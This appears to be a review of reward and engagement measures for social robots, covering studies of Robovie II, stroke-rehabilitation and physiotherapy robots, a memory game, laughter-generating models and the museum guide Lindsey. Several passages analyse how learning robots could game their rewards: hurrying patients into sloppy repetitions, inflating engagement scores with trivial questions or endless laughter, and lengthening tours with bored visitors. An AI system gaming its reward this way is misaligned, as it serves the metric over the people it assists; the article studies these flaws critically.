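The meaning of gaze near a robot is still unsettled. *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of the very humanlike robot Ameca, cites recent evidence that gaze reliably predicts comfort when two people stand at different distances from each other, but leaves open whether this also holds for humanlike robots.

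### The researchers' reply

Mitsunaga and colleagues argue that the robot adapted at least partly to 11 of the 12 people. This matches ATR's groups, in which only subject 9 counts as a failure. But counting partial adaptation as success is generous, because with six settings that start near the right values and have wide acceptable ranges, at least one or two would probably look fine by luck.

They also argue, with good evidence, that people's stated preferences are unreliable. The robot's final settings for gaze and speed were far from what subject 5 had preferred, but subject 5 said both were fine. Subject 3 chose a robot that looked at them all the time, yet was satisfied with one that did so about 75% of the time. Subject 7 said the robot had stood too close, even though its distances were mostly within the range that subject 7 had called acceptable. The researchers had measured that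 range with the robot moving at normal speed, but it sped up during the session to suit subject 7, and people may well want more room around a faster robot.

This argument also weakens the successes. If a stated preference is a poor guide to comfort, a robot that matches it hasn't clearly made anyone comfortable. What people said about the session is probably better evidence, and by that measure five of the 12 were happy with how the robot behaved.

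Their last point is that different people need different reward functions. The three aborted runs make this hard to dispute. But the robot then has to work out which formula suits a person before it can rely on the score. A person who stands still and watches could be perfectly happy, or could be like the people in those three runs.

ATR's patent adapts the robot's settings to each person but uses the same reward formula for everyone. The robot saves each person's settings for their next visit, and it gives a newcomer the settings of someone with a similar face and height, or else the average. If the robot misreads someone, it will use the resulting settings again on their next visit and may also use them with a newcomer who looks similar. The patent suggests adding other signs of discomfort to the reward, including loud footsteps, a jiggling leg and facial expressions. Facial expressions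 might have caught the three people whom the formula missed.

Kanda and colleagues had a different worry in 2003. They thought a robot could use their estimate of people's opinions to adapt, but doubted that always switching to whatever scored highest would keep people happy for long. They suggested the robot might sometimes have to do things with a lower score to keep the interaction going. Robovie II had no such long-term strategy, and half an hour was too short to find out whether it needed one.

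### Asking people to report discomfort

A later experiment bears on whether the learning method or the formula was at fault, because it used nearly the same method but took the reward straight from the user. In *User-adaptive Coordination of Agent Communicative Behavior in Spoken Dialogue*, Dohsaka, Kanemoto and colleagues (2010) had 32 adults play a quiz with one or two robots, which gave hints about a famous person. Whenever a robot's pauses or gaze bothered them, the players pressed one of three buttons to show how much. The program added up the presses for each hint, adjusted for the length of the conversation, and used the total as a negative reward.

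The system learned four settings: two kinds of pause, the length of the robot's gaze and the time between hints. After 15 updates, players rated the pauses and the gaze as significantly more appropriate than before, in games with one robot and in games with two.

So the method can apparently work with real people when it has a more direct signal. The comparison isn't fair, though, because each player spent about two hours on the quiz, four times as long as people spent with Robovie II. Dohsaka and colleagues also had no group whose robots kept fixed settings, so some of the improvement could come from players getting used to the robots.

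In one useful change to the method, they had the program shrink its steps when the strongest discomfort in a round was low compared with the worst it had ever recorded, so a contented player's settings would mostly stay where they were. This complicates one of their findings. They report that the settings changed less and less as the game went on, and take this as a sign of convergence, but the steps would also shrink if players got tired of pressing buttons.

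The same change would not have solved Robovie II's problem with motionless people. A person who stands and stares gives a reward of 500, which the program would treat as a strong signal, whereas a player who presses nothing gives a reward of zero. Dohsaka and colleagues still regard the buttons as a first step and would rather have the program estimate discomfort from pauses, gaze and other behaviour, which would bring back Robovie II's problem.

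### A penalty for bothering passers-by

Robovie II's formula has no separate term for discomfort, which is assumed to show up as movement or a turned head. In *Can Robot Attract Passersby without Causing Discomfort by User-Centered Reinforcement Learning?*, Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues (2019) included an explicit penalty for discomfort in their reward. Their robot stood at an office entrance and offered a service to passersby. A reward for attracting attention alone would encourage the robot to call out to everybody, and a sudden greeting can startle someone who only wants to get to work.

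The robot used Q-learning. In some situations, it began with an estimate of 1 for calling out and 0 for staying quiet. After learning, the estimate was about −1 for calling out and about 1 for staying quiet. The robot had learned to leave people alone when they were not going to use the service.

Accuracy, the share of encounters that the robot handled correctly by the researchers' definition, rose from 0.322 before learning to 0.811 after it. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the robot can get people's attention without causing them discomfort. However, while the robot made fewer unwanted calls, fewer people used the service as well, so much of the gain came from keeping quiet. If most passers-by want nothing from a robot, one that never spoke would score quite well on accuracy without helping anyone.

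The penalty has the same weakness as Robovie II's score, because the researchers inferred discomfort from behaviour instead of asking people. Someone who disliked the greeting but kept walking at the same pace might look the same as someone who didn't mind it. Ozaki and colleagues based their reward on earlier studies and say it is hard to write a new one for each case. They also assumed everybody walks alone, so the robot had no way to handle a group in which one person wants to stop and the others don't.

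## Exercise and assistance robots: counting repetitions and weighing attention against performance

People who met Robovie II had nothing to do except interact with it. Someone doing arm exercises, memorising a list or collecting medical supplies has a task, and may do it best while looking away from the robot. Designers can reward the robot for the person's progress, the person's attention, or a mixture of the two.

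### A reward for every exercise

Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić (2008), in *User—robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*, rewarded a robot for the patient's progress, measured by the number of exercises the person did. A stroke can leave one arm weak, and patients recover some of its use by exercising it. The robot, a wheeled base with a camera and speakers, moved around nearby and offered encouragement but never touched the person.

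The exercise was to move pencils from a bin on the left to a bin on the right, which stood on a scale. Every second, the program counted the pencils moved in the previous 15 seconds. It averaged these counts over 60 seconds to get the reward for the robot's current settings. If the reward fell below 7, or about one pencil every 2.1 seconds, the robot began trying other settings, using the same gradient method as Robovie II. After ten minutes the threshold dropped to 6, or one pencil every 2.5 seconds, because people get tired.

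The robot could change three settings, and the choices depended on how outgoing the person was, according to a personality questionnaire:

| Setting | Extroverts | Introverts |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy style | Coach-like, very challenging, stimulating, encouraging | Supportive, educative, comforting, nurturing |
| Distance | 0.7, 1.2 or 1.7 m | 1.2, 1.7 or 2.2 m |
| Speed | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 m/s | 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 m/s |

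It started with the first choice in each list.

The lower threshold only partly allows for fatigue. It affects when the robot starts looking for better settings, but the robot still compares those settings by their raw counts. If a person slows down steadily during the search, the settings the robot tries last will look worst.

The counts also mix exercises done under different settings, because each count covers the last 15 seconds. One second after a change, 14 of those seconds belong to the previous settings. If a person exercises at a steady pace, about 12% of each minute's reward would come from exercises done before the change, unless the program discards them.

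### How well the robot matched people

All the participants were healthy and used their weaker arm. In two experiments with 12 people each, they moved pencils for 15 minutes and then said which settings they preferred. Tapus and colleagues compared these preferences with the settings the robot had used most.

In the first of these experiments, the therapy style matched for 11 of the 12 people and the distance for nine. The robot often chose the wrong speed, but many participants could not tell the three speeds apart. In the second experiment, four recorded voices replaced the therapy styles, and the robot mostly used the person's favourite voice for nine people. The other three had exercised almost equally fast with their favourite voice and with the one the robot used most, so both voices earned nearly the same reward.

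These matches are surprisingly good for so little learning. In the second experiment, the robot tried five combinations of settings before each update. At a minute per combination, a session had room for three updates at most, whereas Robovie II needed about ten with ordinary people. Some of the matches may have required no learning, because the robot started at the closest distance, which people generally liked, and kept its settings as long as the count stayed above the threshold. No group exercised with a robot with fixed settings, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed.

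Tapus and Matarić (2007), in *Socially Assistive Robots*, report that people did "more or longer trials" when the robot's style suited their personality, but the evidence they give is for longer ones. In an earlier experiment with 19 people, extroverts stayed for an average of 8.1 minutes with a challenging robot and 5.2 with a gentle one, while introverts stayed for 6.1 and 7.4 minutes respectively. Neither article reports how many exercises people did, although the robot was meant to raise that number. Even the times are somewhat unreliable, because the robot sometimes mistook a person's breathing for the word "stop" and ended the session.

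### What a count leaves out

Counting exercises avoids the main problem with Robovie II's formula, because the reward depends only on how many exercises a person does, regardless of how much attention they give the robot.

But a count treats all repetitions alike. The scale under the bin registers a pencil whether the person carried it across with a full movement of the weak arm or leaned over and dropped it in, a difference that could determine whether the exercise helps a patient. The robot could therefore game its reward by hurrying people. Its coach-like style included phrases such as "Move! Move!", and if these led someone to do more but sloppier repetitions, the robot would earn a higher reward for using them. Tapus and colleagues do not report that this happened, but it could not have been detected from the reward they used.

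A count also leaves out pain and exhaustion. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, warn that a robot rewarded only for repetitions would push patients and might injure them. Their robot, a 165 cm humanoid called ARI, leads shoulder exercises and decides how many repetitions to ask for in each of 18 sets. Its reward includes the patient's own account of the effort:

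reward = 0.8 × (repetitions done ÷ repetitions expected)² + 0.2 × (1 − (effort − 3)² ÷ a)

The expected number is what the patient can manage in that set on that day. Effort is a rating on a standard scale where 3 is moderate and 10 is maximal. The value of a is 3 for ratings from 3 to 8, and 2 for ratings below 2 or above 8. The program then rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. Here are some invented cases before rescaling, for a patient who can manage ten repetitions:

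| Repetitions done | Effort | Repetition part | Effort part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.80 | −0.87 | −0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.31 |

Effort has a quarter of the weight of repetitions, but it can cancel the whole reward for them because the penalty grows with the square of effort's distance from 3. The weights alone therefore give a poor idea of how much each term affects the reward.

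Two motion sensors on the arm count the repetitions. After each exercise, the robot asks how it felt, and the language model GPT-4 turns the answer into a rating. These ratings matched a physiotherapist's exactly 48% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. On average they were slightly higher than the physiotherapist's (3.64 against 3.06), which is safer than being too low because a higher rating makes the robot ask for less.

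### Training on simulated patients

Bettosi and colleagues asked 33 healthcare practitioners to play patients because they did not want to try an untested robot on real ones. Most were physiotherapists or occupational therapists, with an average of about ten years' experience. A researcher secretly controlled the robot in 63 sessions, some of which were too hard or too easy. The team used the results to build simulated patients with low, average or high tolerance for exertion, and trained the robot on them.

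The robot learned to adjust its demands, but not perfectly. On simulated patients' bad days, it asked for too many repetitions per set, by an average of 0.27 for patients with low tolerance, 0.92 for those with average tolerance and 1.10 for those with high tolerance. On a good day, it asked patients with low tolerance for 0.76 too few. Bettosi and colleagues point out that the robot has no information about a patient's condition before the session starts, and suggest an initial assessment.

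A more serious weakness is that being asked for too much has no later effect on the simulated patients. If the robot asks for 15 repetitions when the patient can manage 10, the patient does 10, reports a high effort, and can do just as many in the next set as if the robot had asked for 10. This is also why the reward needs the effort term. If it counted only repetitions, asking for too few would lower the reward and asking for too many would not, so an uncertain robot would always do best to ask for a high number.

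The practitioners did not behave like the simulated patients. In sessions where the robot demanded too much, the least tolerant group completed only 18% of the repetitions it asked for. A robot trained on the simulated patients could not learn that pushing someone early can ruin the rest of the session.

The new reward still does not measure the quality of repetitions. The sensors detect repetitions as peaks in the arm's movement, so a shallow repetition may count as much as a full one. Bettosi and colleagues suggest adding range of motion, mainly as a better sign of fatigue. They had not yet tested the policy with patients.

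### Adding engagement to performance

Neither of these exercise rewards includes attention. Stolarz and colleagues compared rewards with and without it, using a memory game played with the robot QTrobot. The robot reads out a sequence of three, five or seven emotion words, such as "happy" or "angry", and the person repeats it by choosing pictures on a tablet. Before each of the ten sequences in a session, the robot either chooses a length or keeps the same length and gives encouraging or challenging feedback.

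A correct answer is worth 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on length, and a wrong one is worth −1. Several times a second, a program labels the person as engaged (1) or disengaged (−1) based on head position, facial expression and gaze direction. The engagement score is the average of these labels. The program learned to assign them from recordings of people acting engaged or disengaged, so the score is learned even though the formula that uses it is hand-built.

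The researchers compared three rewards:

- points
- 3 × engagement
- points + 3 × engagement

The researchers recorded 20 students and staff members playing the game and sorted them into a more engaged group of 11 and a less engaged group of nine. The two groups were about equally good at remembering sequences. The researchers then built a simulated player from each group and trained the robot on these simulated players with Q-learning, repeating the training 30 times.

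When rewarded only for engagement, the robot learned the policy with the lowest game scores. Rewarding only points led to the lowest engagement for the less engaged player, who did best on both measures with the combined reward. For the more engaged player, the combined reward had no advantage over points alone, and engagement was similar under all three rewards.

So attention was useful as an extra signal but a poor substitute for performance. However, the same program supplied both the engagement part of the reward and the data for judging whether engagement had improved. If the program misread people's engagement, the same error was built into the simulated players.

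### The tablet, closed eyes and a distant chair

The program misread people in at least three ways. Their engagement scores generally rose when the robot was talking and fell when they entered their answers, because they had to look down at the tablet. They were still playing the game, and entering answers was the part that earned points. The researchers avoided some of this error by averaging engagement only over periods when people were supposed to be attending to the robot.

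That doesn't help with participants who closed their eyes to listen because they preferred to memorise the words that way. Stolarz and colleagues suggest this is one reason some "disengaged" players did better than engaged ones. The table below shows what the combined reward would be if the program scored such a person as fully disengaged.

| What the person does | Points | Engagement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
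| Watches the robot, gets five words right | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Watches the robot, gets five words wrong | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closes their eyes, gets five words right | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Closes their eyes, gets seven words right | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The robot gets a higher reward when someone watches it and answers wrongly than when someone concentrates with their eyes shut and answers perfectly. This is because engagement has a weight of 3 and can change the reward by 6 points, while the answer can change it by only 4.

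Mistaking closed eyes for inattention might do little harm if a person keeps their eyes closed all the time. The penalty is then the same whatever the robot does, so in a game of fixed length it doesn't change which action is best. The mistake does harm when it depends on the robot's action. If people close their eyes mainly for long sequences, because those are harder to remember, the robot will learn to avoid long sequences.

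The program also tended to score people as disengaged if they sat too far from the robot, even when they were looking straight at it. Stolarz and colleagues think this may explain why some people seemed disengaged throughout. The "less engaged" group could therefore include people who sat further back, in which case the robot would have learned a separate policy for them because of their distance from it.

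### How the points changed the difficulty

With the original points, the robot mostly learned to give five-word sequences. This is reasonable, since about 90% of participants called five words "just right" and about as many found seven too difficult. But the researchers worried that people would get bored, so they tried giving more points for long sequences.

If we ignore engagement and later rounds, a seven-word sequence is worth choosing when the person's chance of getting it right is a large enough fraction of their chance with five words. The table shows this fraction, calculated from the formulas, alongside the number of game situations in which the trained robot chose seven words.

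| Points for 3, 5 and 7 words | Weight of engagement | Fraction needed | Situations, more engaged player | Situations, less engaged player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 71% | 6 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 8 | 50% | 14 | 7 |

Doubling the points hardly changes the choice between five and seven words, but squaring them changes it a lot. The researchers also raised the weight of engagement each time, so the points may not explain the whole difference. They preferred the doubled points because the squared ones made the game harder without clearly improving performance or engagement.

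A high weight for engagement caused a problem when a supervisor corrected the robot's choices. With doubled points and a weight of 5, a correct answer to five words earns a reward of 4 − 5 = −1 if the program scores the person as fully disengaged. Because the robot's estimates start at zero, an action that the supervisor rightly chose can then rank below actions the robot has never tried, and the robot learns to avoid it.

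Six people later played with the real robot. All six scored higher in their fourth session with a supervised robot, when the supervisor had stopped making corrections, than in their first. Two of the four people whose robot used the weight of 5 improved very little, and Stolarz and colleagues suspect the weight was the reason. Practice could explain much of the others' improvement. No one in either study was a therapy patient, although the researchers hope to use the method with autistic children.

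### Whether people want a robot to step in

A low engagement score can also prompt a robot to intervene, on the assumption that a person who looks away needs help or encouragement. Hriscu and colleagues tested something close to this in their hospital experiment, comparing an insistent robot that spoke up when people turned away with a more restrained one.

The volunteers moved between five tables to choose food, drinks and medication. Some choices required medical knowledge, and the robot was the volunteers' only source of help. Everyone did the task once with each version of the robot, in random order.

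| Average per session | Insistent robot | Restrained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 303 s | 342 s |
| Moves between tables | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| Times the person spoke | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| Times the robot spoke | 28.1 | 25.8 |

People spoke more and stayed longer with the robot that made fewer demands, so a score based on conversation or time would favour it. But people did not necessarily enjoy it more. Some said they felt less supported and more isolated, and longer sessions with this robot were associated with less pleasant feelings and a lower opinion of its intelligence.

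Preferences were almost evenly split among the 29 people who had one. A significant result on the researchers' test required at least 20 of them to choose the restrained robot, so the study can't rule out a moderate preference either way. People who preferred the restrained robot said they valued their independence and that constant offers of help made them feel less competent. Those who preferred the insistent robot agreed that it was more intrusive but liked having company in an unfamiliar place.

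Participants could prefer the insistent robot without wanting it to react when they turned away. It also stayed close to them, which most found unnecessary and invasive, and it would not hold a proper conversation unless they faced it. A fairer test would change only the prompts and keep the robot's movements and answers the same.

A robot that responds to lost attention will also tend to interrupt people at bad moments, because people often look away from a robot when they are busy with something else. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a computer system interrupted people either during a task or at a natural break. Interruptions during the task made people slower, more anxious and more likely to make mistakes.

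The restrained robot offered to come over when someone turned towards it without speaking. This is probably a better cue, since Cheng and Hindriks found that people tend to look up at a robot when they finish a task. A patient who stops exercising and gazes out of the window may well need a prompt, but a robot that counts repetitions can detect the pause without measuring gaze.

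## Two other ways to score engagement: a rate of connection events and a model trained on human ratings

Sidner and colleagues defined engagement as a connection between people, but most of the scores so far measure one person's behaviour, such as facing the robot or moving pencils. An engineer could instead count the moments when one partner responds to the other. *Recognizing Engagement in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rich, Ponsler and colleagues, 2010) describes four kinds of such moments and measures how often they happen. Other engineers, instead of choosing the signs themselves, train a neural network to imitate people's ratings of video, which is how the museum guide robot Lindsey got its reward.

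### Four kinds of connection event

Rich and colleagues filmed students making canapés across a table. In each of four sessions, an experimenter taught a student how to make them, and that student then taught another. From the films and earlier research, they defined four "connection events":

- **Directed gaze:** one person looks at an object, and may point to it, and the other then looks at it too. The teacher glances at the cream cheese and the learner's eyes follow.
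- **Mutual facial gaze:** one person looks at the other's face, and the other looks back.
- **Adjacency pair:** one person says or does something that calls for a reply, and the reply comes with little delay. A question answered by a nod counts.
- **Backchannel:** the listener gives a brief sign, such as a nod or "uh-huh", while the other person is still talking.

All of these except backchannels can fail, if the response doesn't come in time.

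The score is the mean time between events, measured from the start of one to the start of the next. Suppose events start 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13 seconds into a conversation. The gaps are 2, 1, 6 and 3 seconds, so the mean is 3 seconds. Dividing 1 by the mean gives the pace, here a third of an event per second. Rich and colleagues' program compares the recent mean with the mean for the whole conversation and treats a higher recent mean as evidence that engagement is weakening.

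They analysed about nine minutes of the canapé films. They also had three students play a game in which a humanoid robot asked them to point at a coloured plate, then pointed at it too and named its colour.

| | Canapés (two people) | Pointing game (person and robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Directed gaze, succeeded and failed | 13 and 1 | 19 and 50 |
| Mutual facial gaze, succeeded and failed | 11 and 13 | 43 and 36 |
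| Adjacency pairs, succeeded and failed | 30 and 14 | 21 and 12 |
| Backchannels | 15 | not used |
| Mean time between events | 5.7 s | 3.0 s |
| Longest time between events | 70 s | 9.9 s |

The pace was almost twice as fast in the pointing game. Rich and colleagues think this is because the game is trivial, while making canapés takes thought. A faster pace therefore doesn't show that an activity is more engaging. Long gaps are also weak evidence of trouble. When the researchers checked the 70-second gap and the many failed events in the canapé films, they found that the person who hadn't responded was busy with a detailed task on the table.

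The published mean times between events seem to include failed events. Nine minutes divided by the 69 successful events in the canapé films is 7.8 seconds, while dividing by all 97 events gives 5.6, close to the reported 5.7. If the same is true of the pointing game, its successful events came about 6.5 seconds apart, and much of its faster pace came from failures. If this pace were used as a reward, a robot could raise its score without the person's participation, by repeatedly glancing at someone who ignores it. Later researchers counted only successful events, which prevents this.

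### Rewarding a robot for laughter

Türker, Buçinca and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Engagement and User Experience with a Laughter Responsive Social Robot*, used the pace to evaluate a robot that did not learn. Forty people played a quiz in pairs with a Furhat robot head. For half of the pairs, the robot answered laughter with a laugh, or with a smile if it was speaking. These pairs had a significantly higher pace, and they rated the robot as more responsive to their mood and the interaction as more natural. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked the interaction, how entertaining they found it or how bored they got.

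Türker and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting a robot made everyone enjoy the quiz. The measure may also explain part of the result. Laughs and smiles count as backchannels, and Rich and colleagues' program counts backchannels from either partner. If Türker and colleagues did the same, a robot's own laughs would raise the pace even if nobody felt more engaged.

Mutual gaze was the only kind of event that did not become more frequent with the laughing robot. Its pace fell because amused players often turned to see whether the other player was amused too, and so missed the robot's attempts to make eye contact.

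Members of the same group then used the rate of connection events as a reward. In *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network* (2019), Hussain, Erzin and colleagues wanted a robot to learn when to laugh. The reward at each moment was the number of successful connection events in a 15-second window, divided by 15. They left out directed gaze because there were no objects to look at.

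People would not put up with a robot practising its laugh for days, so the program learned from about ten hours of recorded conversations between pairs of actors. It treated one actor as the robot and the other as the user, and then swapped them to double the data. Forty times a second, it took the sound of the user's voice over the last second as the situation, and laughing or not laughing as the action. This gave about three million examples. Hussain and colleagues trained one program with an existing method and another with their own, and compared the laughs that each would produce with those of the actors:

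| | Average laugh | Longest laugh |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 0.95 s | 9 s |
| Existing method (neural fitted Q-iteration) | 1.15 s | 198 s |
| Their own method (batch-DQN) | 0.76 s | 46 s |

In a companion paper, *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents*, the group reports that its programs also laughed too often. They chose to laugh much more often than not, while the actors laughed about 1.5% of the time, so the researchers had to add a threshold to limit the laughter.

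Hussain and colleagues explain that the average reward in the recordings was higher during laughs. But people probably laugh most when a conversation is already lively, and laughs count as events, so it is hard to tell from the recordings how much of the higher reward the laughter caused. The recordings also contain no laugh longer than about nine seconds, so the programs had no data showing that a three-minute laugh would keep anyone's attention. A real listener would presumably stop responding, and the pace would drop.

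So the long laughs come from a faulty prediction as well as a faulty reward. The researchers estimated that the best program in the companion paper would earn 30.7, compared with 21.5 for the actors, but they based these estimates on the same recordings and the same reward. The programs also discounted future rewards by 1% at every step. At 40 steps per second, a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 2% of an immediate one, so a listener's slowly growing irritation would hardly have affected what the programs learned.

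Hussain and colleagues checked how long the laughs were because they expected very long ones to make people uncomfortable, and they proposed adding constraints. In a later project, *Training socially engaging robots*, Erzin, Hussain and colleagues (2022) trained a program to nod and smile, then tested it with people who made up a story with an expressive robot head. They report encouraging engagement values and participant feedback. They computed the engagement values from backchannels, mutual gaze and adjacency pairs, much like the earlier reward, so the participants' feedback is the more independent evidence.

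### Raising the pace with trivial questions

A talking robot could also raise the pace by prompting many trivial connection events. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these researchers report it.

If a robot explains something for 15 seconds while the listener looks back at it once and nods twice, there are three events, or 0.2 per second. If the robot instead asks "Ready?" or "All right so far?" every three seconds, and the listener looks up and answers each time, there are ten events in 15 seconds, or 0.67 per second. This more than triples the robot's reward, even though it has explained nothing. A history constraint like the iCub's would not prevent this, because the listener does respond every time.

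The reward also encourages interruptions. With a 15-second window, a robot would have earned no reward for 55 seconds of the 70-second gap in the canapé films. It could have earned some by asking a question at any point in those 55 seconds, if the learner had looked up from the crackers to answer.

### Training a network on people's ratings

Lindsey is a wheeled robot that in 2018 began guiding visitors around the archaeology gallery of The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, England. *Are You Still With Me?* describes how researchers trained the network that produces Lindsey's engagement score.

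Three students watched videos from the camera in the robot's head. They imagined being the guide, and moved a joystick to show from moment to moment how engaged the visitors seemed. Together they rated 94 videos, which lasted just under six hours and showed 227 people, including 89 children and teenagers. The instructions included these examples:

- Looking at the robot's head, its screen or the exhibit means high engagement.
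- Following the tour but looking annoyed, gazing around or checking a phone means medium engagement.
- Standing far away, turning their back or talking to others means low engagement.
- Being out of the camera's view means low engagement.
- If a face is partly hidden, the rater should guess.

The rule about exhibits avoids a common mistake of gaze-based scores, which treat looking away from the robot as a loss of interest. But the rule about leaving the camera's view introduces another error, because a visitor who steps out of view to see an exhibit better gets the same rating as one who has left the museum.

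The raters agreed moderately well. On a scale where 1 means two raters ranked every moment in the same order, the average agreement between pairs was 0.56 when the researchers smoothed the ratings over one second and 0.72 when they smoothed them over 26 seconds. With one-second smoothing, two of the raters agreed much better with each other (0.71) than either did with the third (0.49 and 0.48).

The network has two parts. The first is a ready-made image-recognition network that turns each video frame into 2,048 numbers. The second takes these numbers for ten frames, about one second of video, and produces a score from 0 to 1. The researchers trained only the second part on the ratings, and tested it on videos not used in training. The typical errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

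| Test videos | Correlation with the ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| No more than one person | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Two or more people | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Adults only | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| At least one child or teenager | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The network agreed with a rater about as well as the raters agreed with one another, which limited how much better training could help. It was least accurate for groups and children, and the raters also agreed least about these. Most of the videos showed groups, and more than half showed at least one child or teenager.

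The researchers also tried the network, without further training, on videos of 54 interactions with Pepper, a different robot in a different place. They compared moments when someone was interacting with Pepper with moments when nobody was, or when an interaction had broken down. If you picked one moment of each kind at random, the network would give the higher score to the interaction 89% of the time. This is a good result for new people and a new camera, though it's easier to detect an interaction than to judge how engaged someone is. The preprint of *Are You Still With Me?* shows three scenes of people near Pepper but not engaging with it, which the network scored 0.58, 0.53 and 0.19.

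### From ratings to reward

In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) used this network to reward Lindsey. The robot's actions included introducing the tour, walking to an exhibit, describing it and giving more detail. The program averaged the engagement scores over each action and classed the average as low (up to ⅓), medium (up to ⅔) or high. The reward was a random number from the same range, so the average reward was ⅙ for low engagement, ½ for medium and ⅚ for high.

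The typical error of a single score is 0.35, which is wider than any of the three ranges. Averaging the scores over an action reduces random errors, but it can't correct a network that consistently scores children too low. The ranges also rate bystanders too highly, since two of the three scenes from the Pepper videos would count as medium engagement.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide point out that the reward is always positive, which favours longer tours. A full tour with bored visitors can therefore earn the robot more reward than a short one with highly engaged visitors. A tour of five exhibits takes at least 12 actions: an introduction, five walks, five descriptions and an ending. If engagement is low throughout, the total reward is about 12 × ⅙ = 2. If the visitors are highly engaged but leave after two actions, it is about 2 × ⅚ = 1.67.

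The reward for an action also doesn't depend on how long it lasts, so the robot can earn more by adding actions. An extra description at each of the five exhibits adds at least 0.83 on average if the visitors don't leave. The robot can't earn reward indefinitely, though, because fixed rules prevent it from taking people to the same exhibit twice or repeating a description.

### What Lindsey learned in the museum

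Before Lindsey began to learn, it visited the exhibits of each tour in a fixed order and asked visitors whether they wanted more detail. In an early count of more than 2,300 tours, visitors completed only about 18%. For eight weeks from December 2021, the robot chose the order itself and decided without asking whether to give more detail. It started with data from thousands of fixed tours, and its learning method added a bonus to the estimates for actions it had rarely tried. The researchers then brought back the fixed tours for two weeks as a check.

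During the learning period, the robot showed visitors 22.8% more exhibits per tour, and the rate of completed tours rose by about 30%. Both figures returned to their old levels when the fixed tours came back. This evidence is better than that for most of the robots in earlier sections, because it comes from ordinary museum visitors and includes a comparison with a robot that did not learn. The robot learned to give extra detail mainly at the start of a tour, and later only to visitors with medium or high engagement.

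However, detected engagement, which the reward was supposed to raise, fell during the learning period. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder to detect after the museum reopened. Masks may well have lowered the scores, since the researchers had trained the network on videos from before the pandemic. But detected engagement was also lower during the learning period than in the two check weeks that followed, and masks can explain that difference only if fewer visitors wore them by then.

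Another possible reason is that longer tours keep people who would otherwise have left, and who may be less interested. The reward permits this because it favours long tours even when visitors are bored.

The robot may also have sometimes continued without an audience. In the fixed tours, it counted a tour as abandoned if nobody answered one of its questions within a minute. The learned tours left out the question about more detail. Unless the robot had another way to detect that visitors had left, some of these tours may have counted as longer or complete when nobody was there. An empty view would count as low engagement, which still gives a positive reward. The reported data can't separate these explanations, and the researchers did not ask visitors whether they enjoyed the new tours more.

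### Inspecting and exploiting the two scores

Connection events are much easier to inspect than the output of a network. Türker and colleagues could plot each kind of event separately, see that mutual gaze had not increased, and find the reason by looking at what players did. When Lindsey's scores fell, the researchers could only suggest that masks were responsible. *Are You Still With Me?* acknowledges that a score based on chosen cues is easier to interpret, but argues that it can miss important events its designers did not think of. The canapé films support this, because none of the four connection events captures two people working contentedly in silence.

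The two scores can also be gamed in different ways. A robot can raise the pace with quick questions or laughter. To raise Lindsey's score, it has to get people to look like the highly engaged visitors in the training videos, and a bright animation on its screen might do that as well as a good description. An engineer can predict the loopholes in the pace from its formula, but would have to find the loopholes in a network by trial and error.

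With unfamiliar people, the measured pace of connection events depends on the time limits set for them. Rich and colleagues tried out different limits themselves and settled on 1.8 seconds for mutual gaze and about 3 seconds for directed gaze and adjacency pairs. Somebody who needs four seconds to answer would fail every adjacency pair, however interested they were. An engineer who notices this can raise the limit, whereas correcting a network that misjudges children requires more rated videos of children.

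A blocked view probably does less harm to the rate of connection events, because the robot can still hear replies when it can't see a face. Lindsey's network uses only video. Its raters guessed at engagement when a face was partly hidden, so the network may have learned to use posture and position. It gave high scores in some of the Pepper videos where a program that reads faces would struggle. But it is meant to give a low score to anyone completely out of view.

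### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about images or video in words, and engineers can ask it to rate engagement without training it on rated examples. The accuracy of the ratings depends heavily on the model. In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), small open models sorted videos into four levels of engagement with 29% to 45% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

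Stronger models did well at rating the rapport between customers and a small robot that a person controlled remotely in a Japanese drugstore. Rapport, the quality of the relationship between two partners, overlaps with engagement. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI*, Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models got the same definitions and examples of behaviour as three human raters and scored the same eight statements, so an engineer can see which statements lowered a rating.

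Gemini performed well alone, and combining its ratings with those of trained audio and video models gave the best results. Accuracy varied with the length of the conversation and the number of people. The 62 conversations averaged less than a minute, and the researchers excluded groups of four or more and sessions with children under about six, which would probably have been harder to rate.

In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) used a model to judge whether people in a university café wanted a rubbish-bin robot to approach. They tested it on recordings of a robot that a researcher had driven around for five days. The model examines a two-second clip only after a simple detector detects a shift of gaze or someone within 1.2 metres. This cut the number of requests to the model from 487 to 129.

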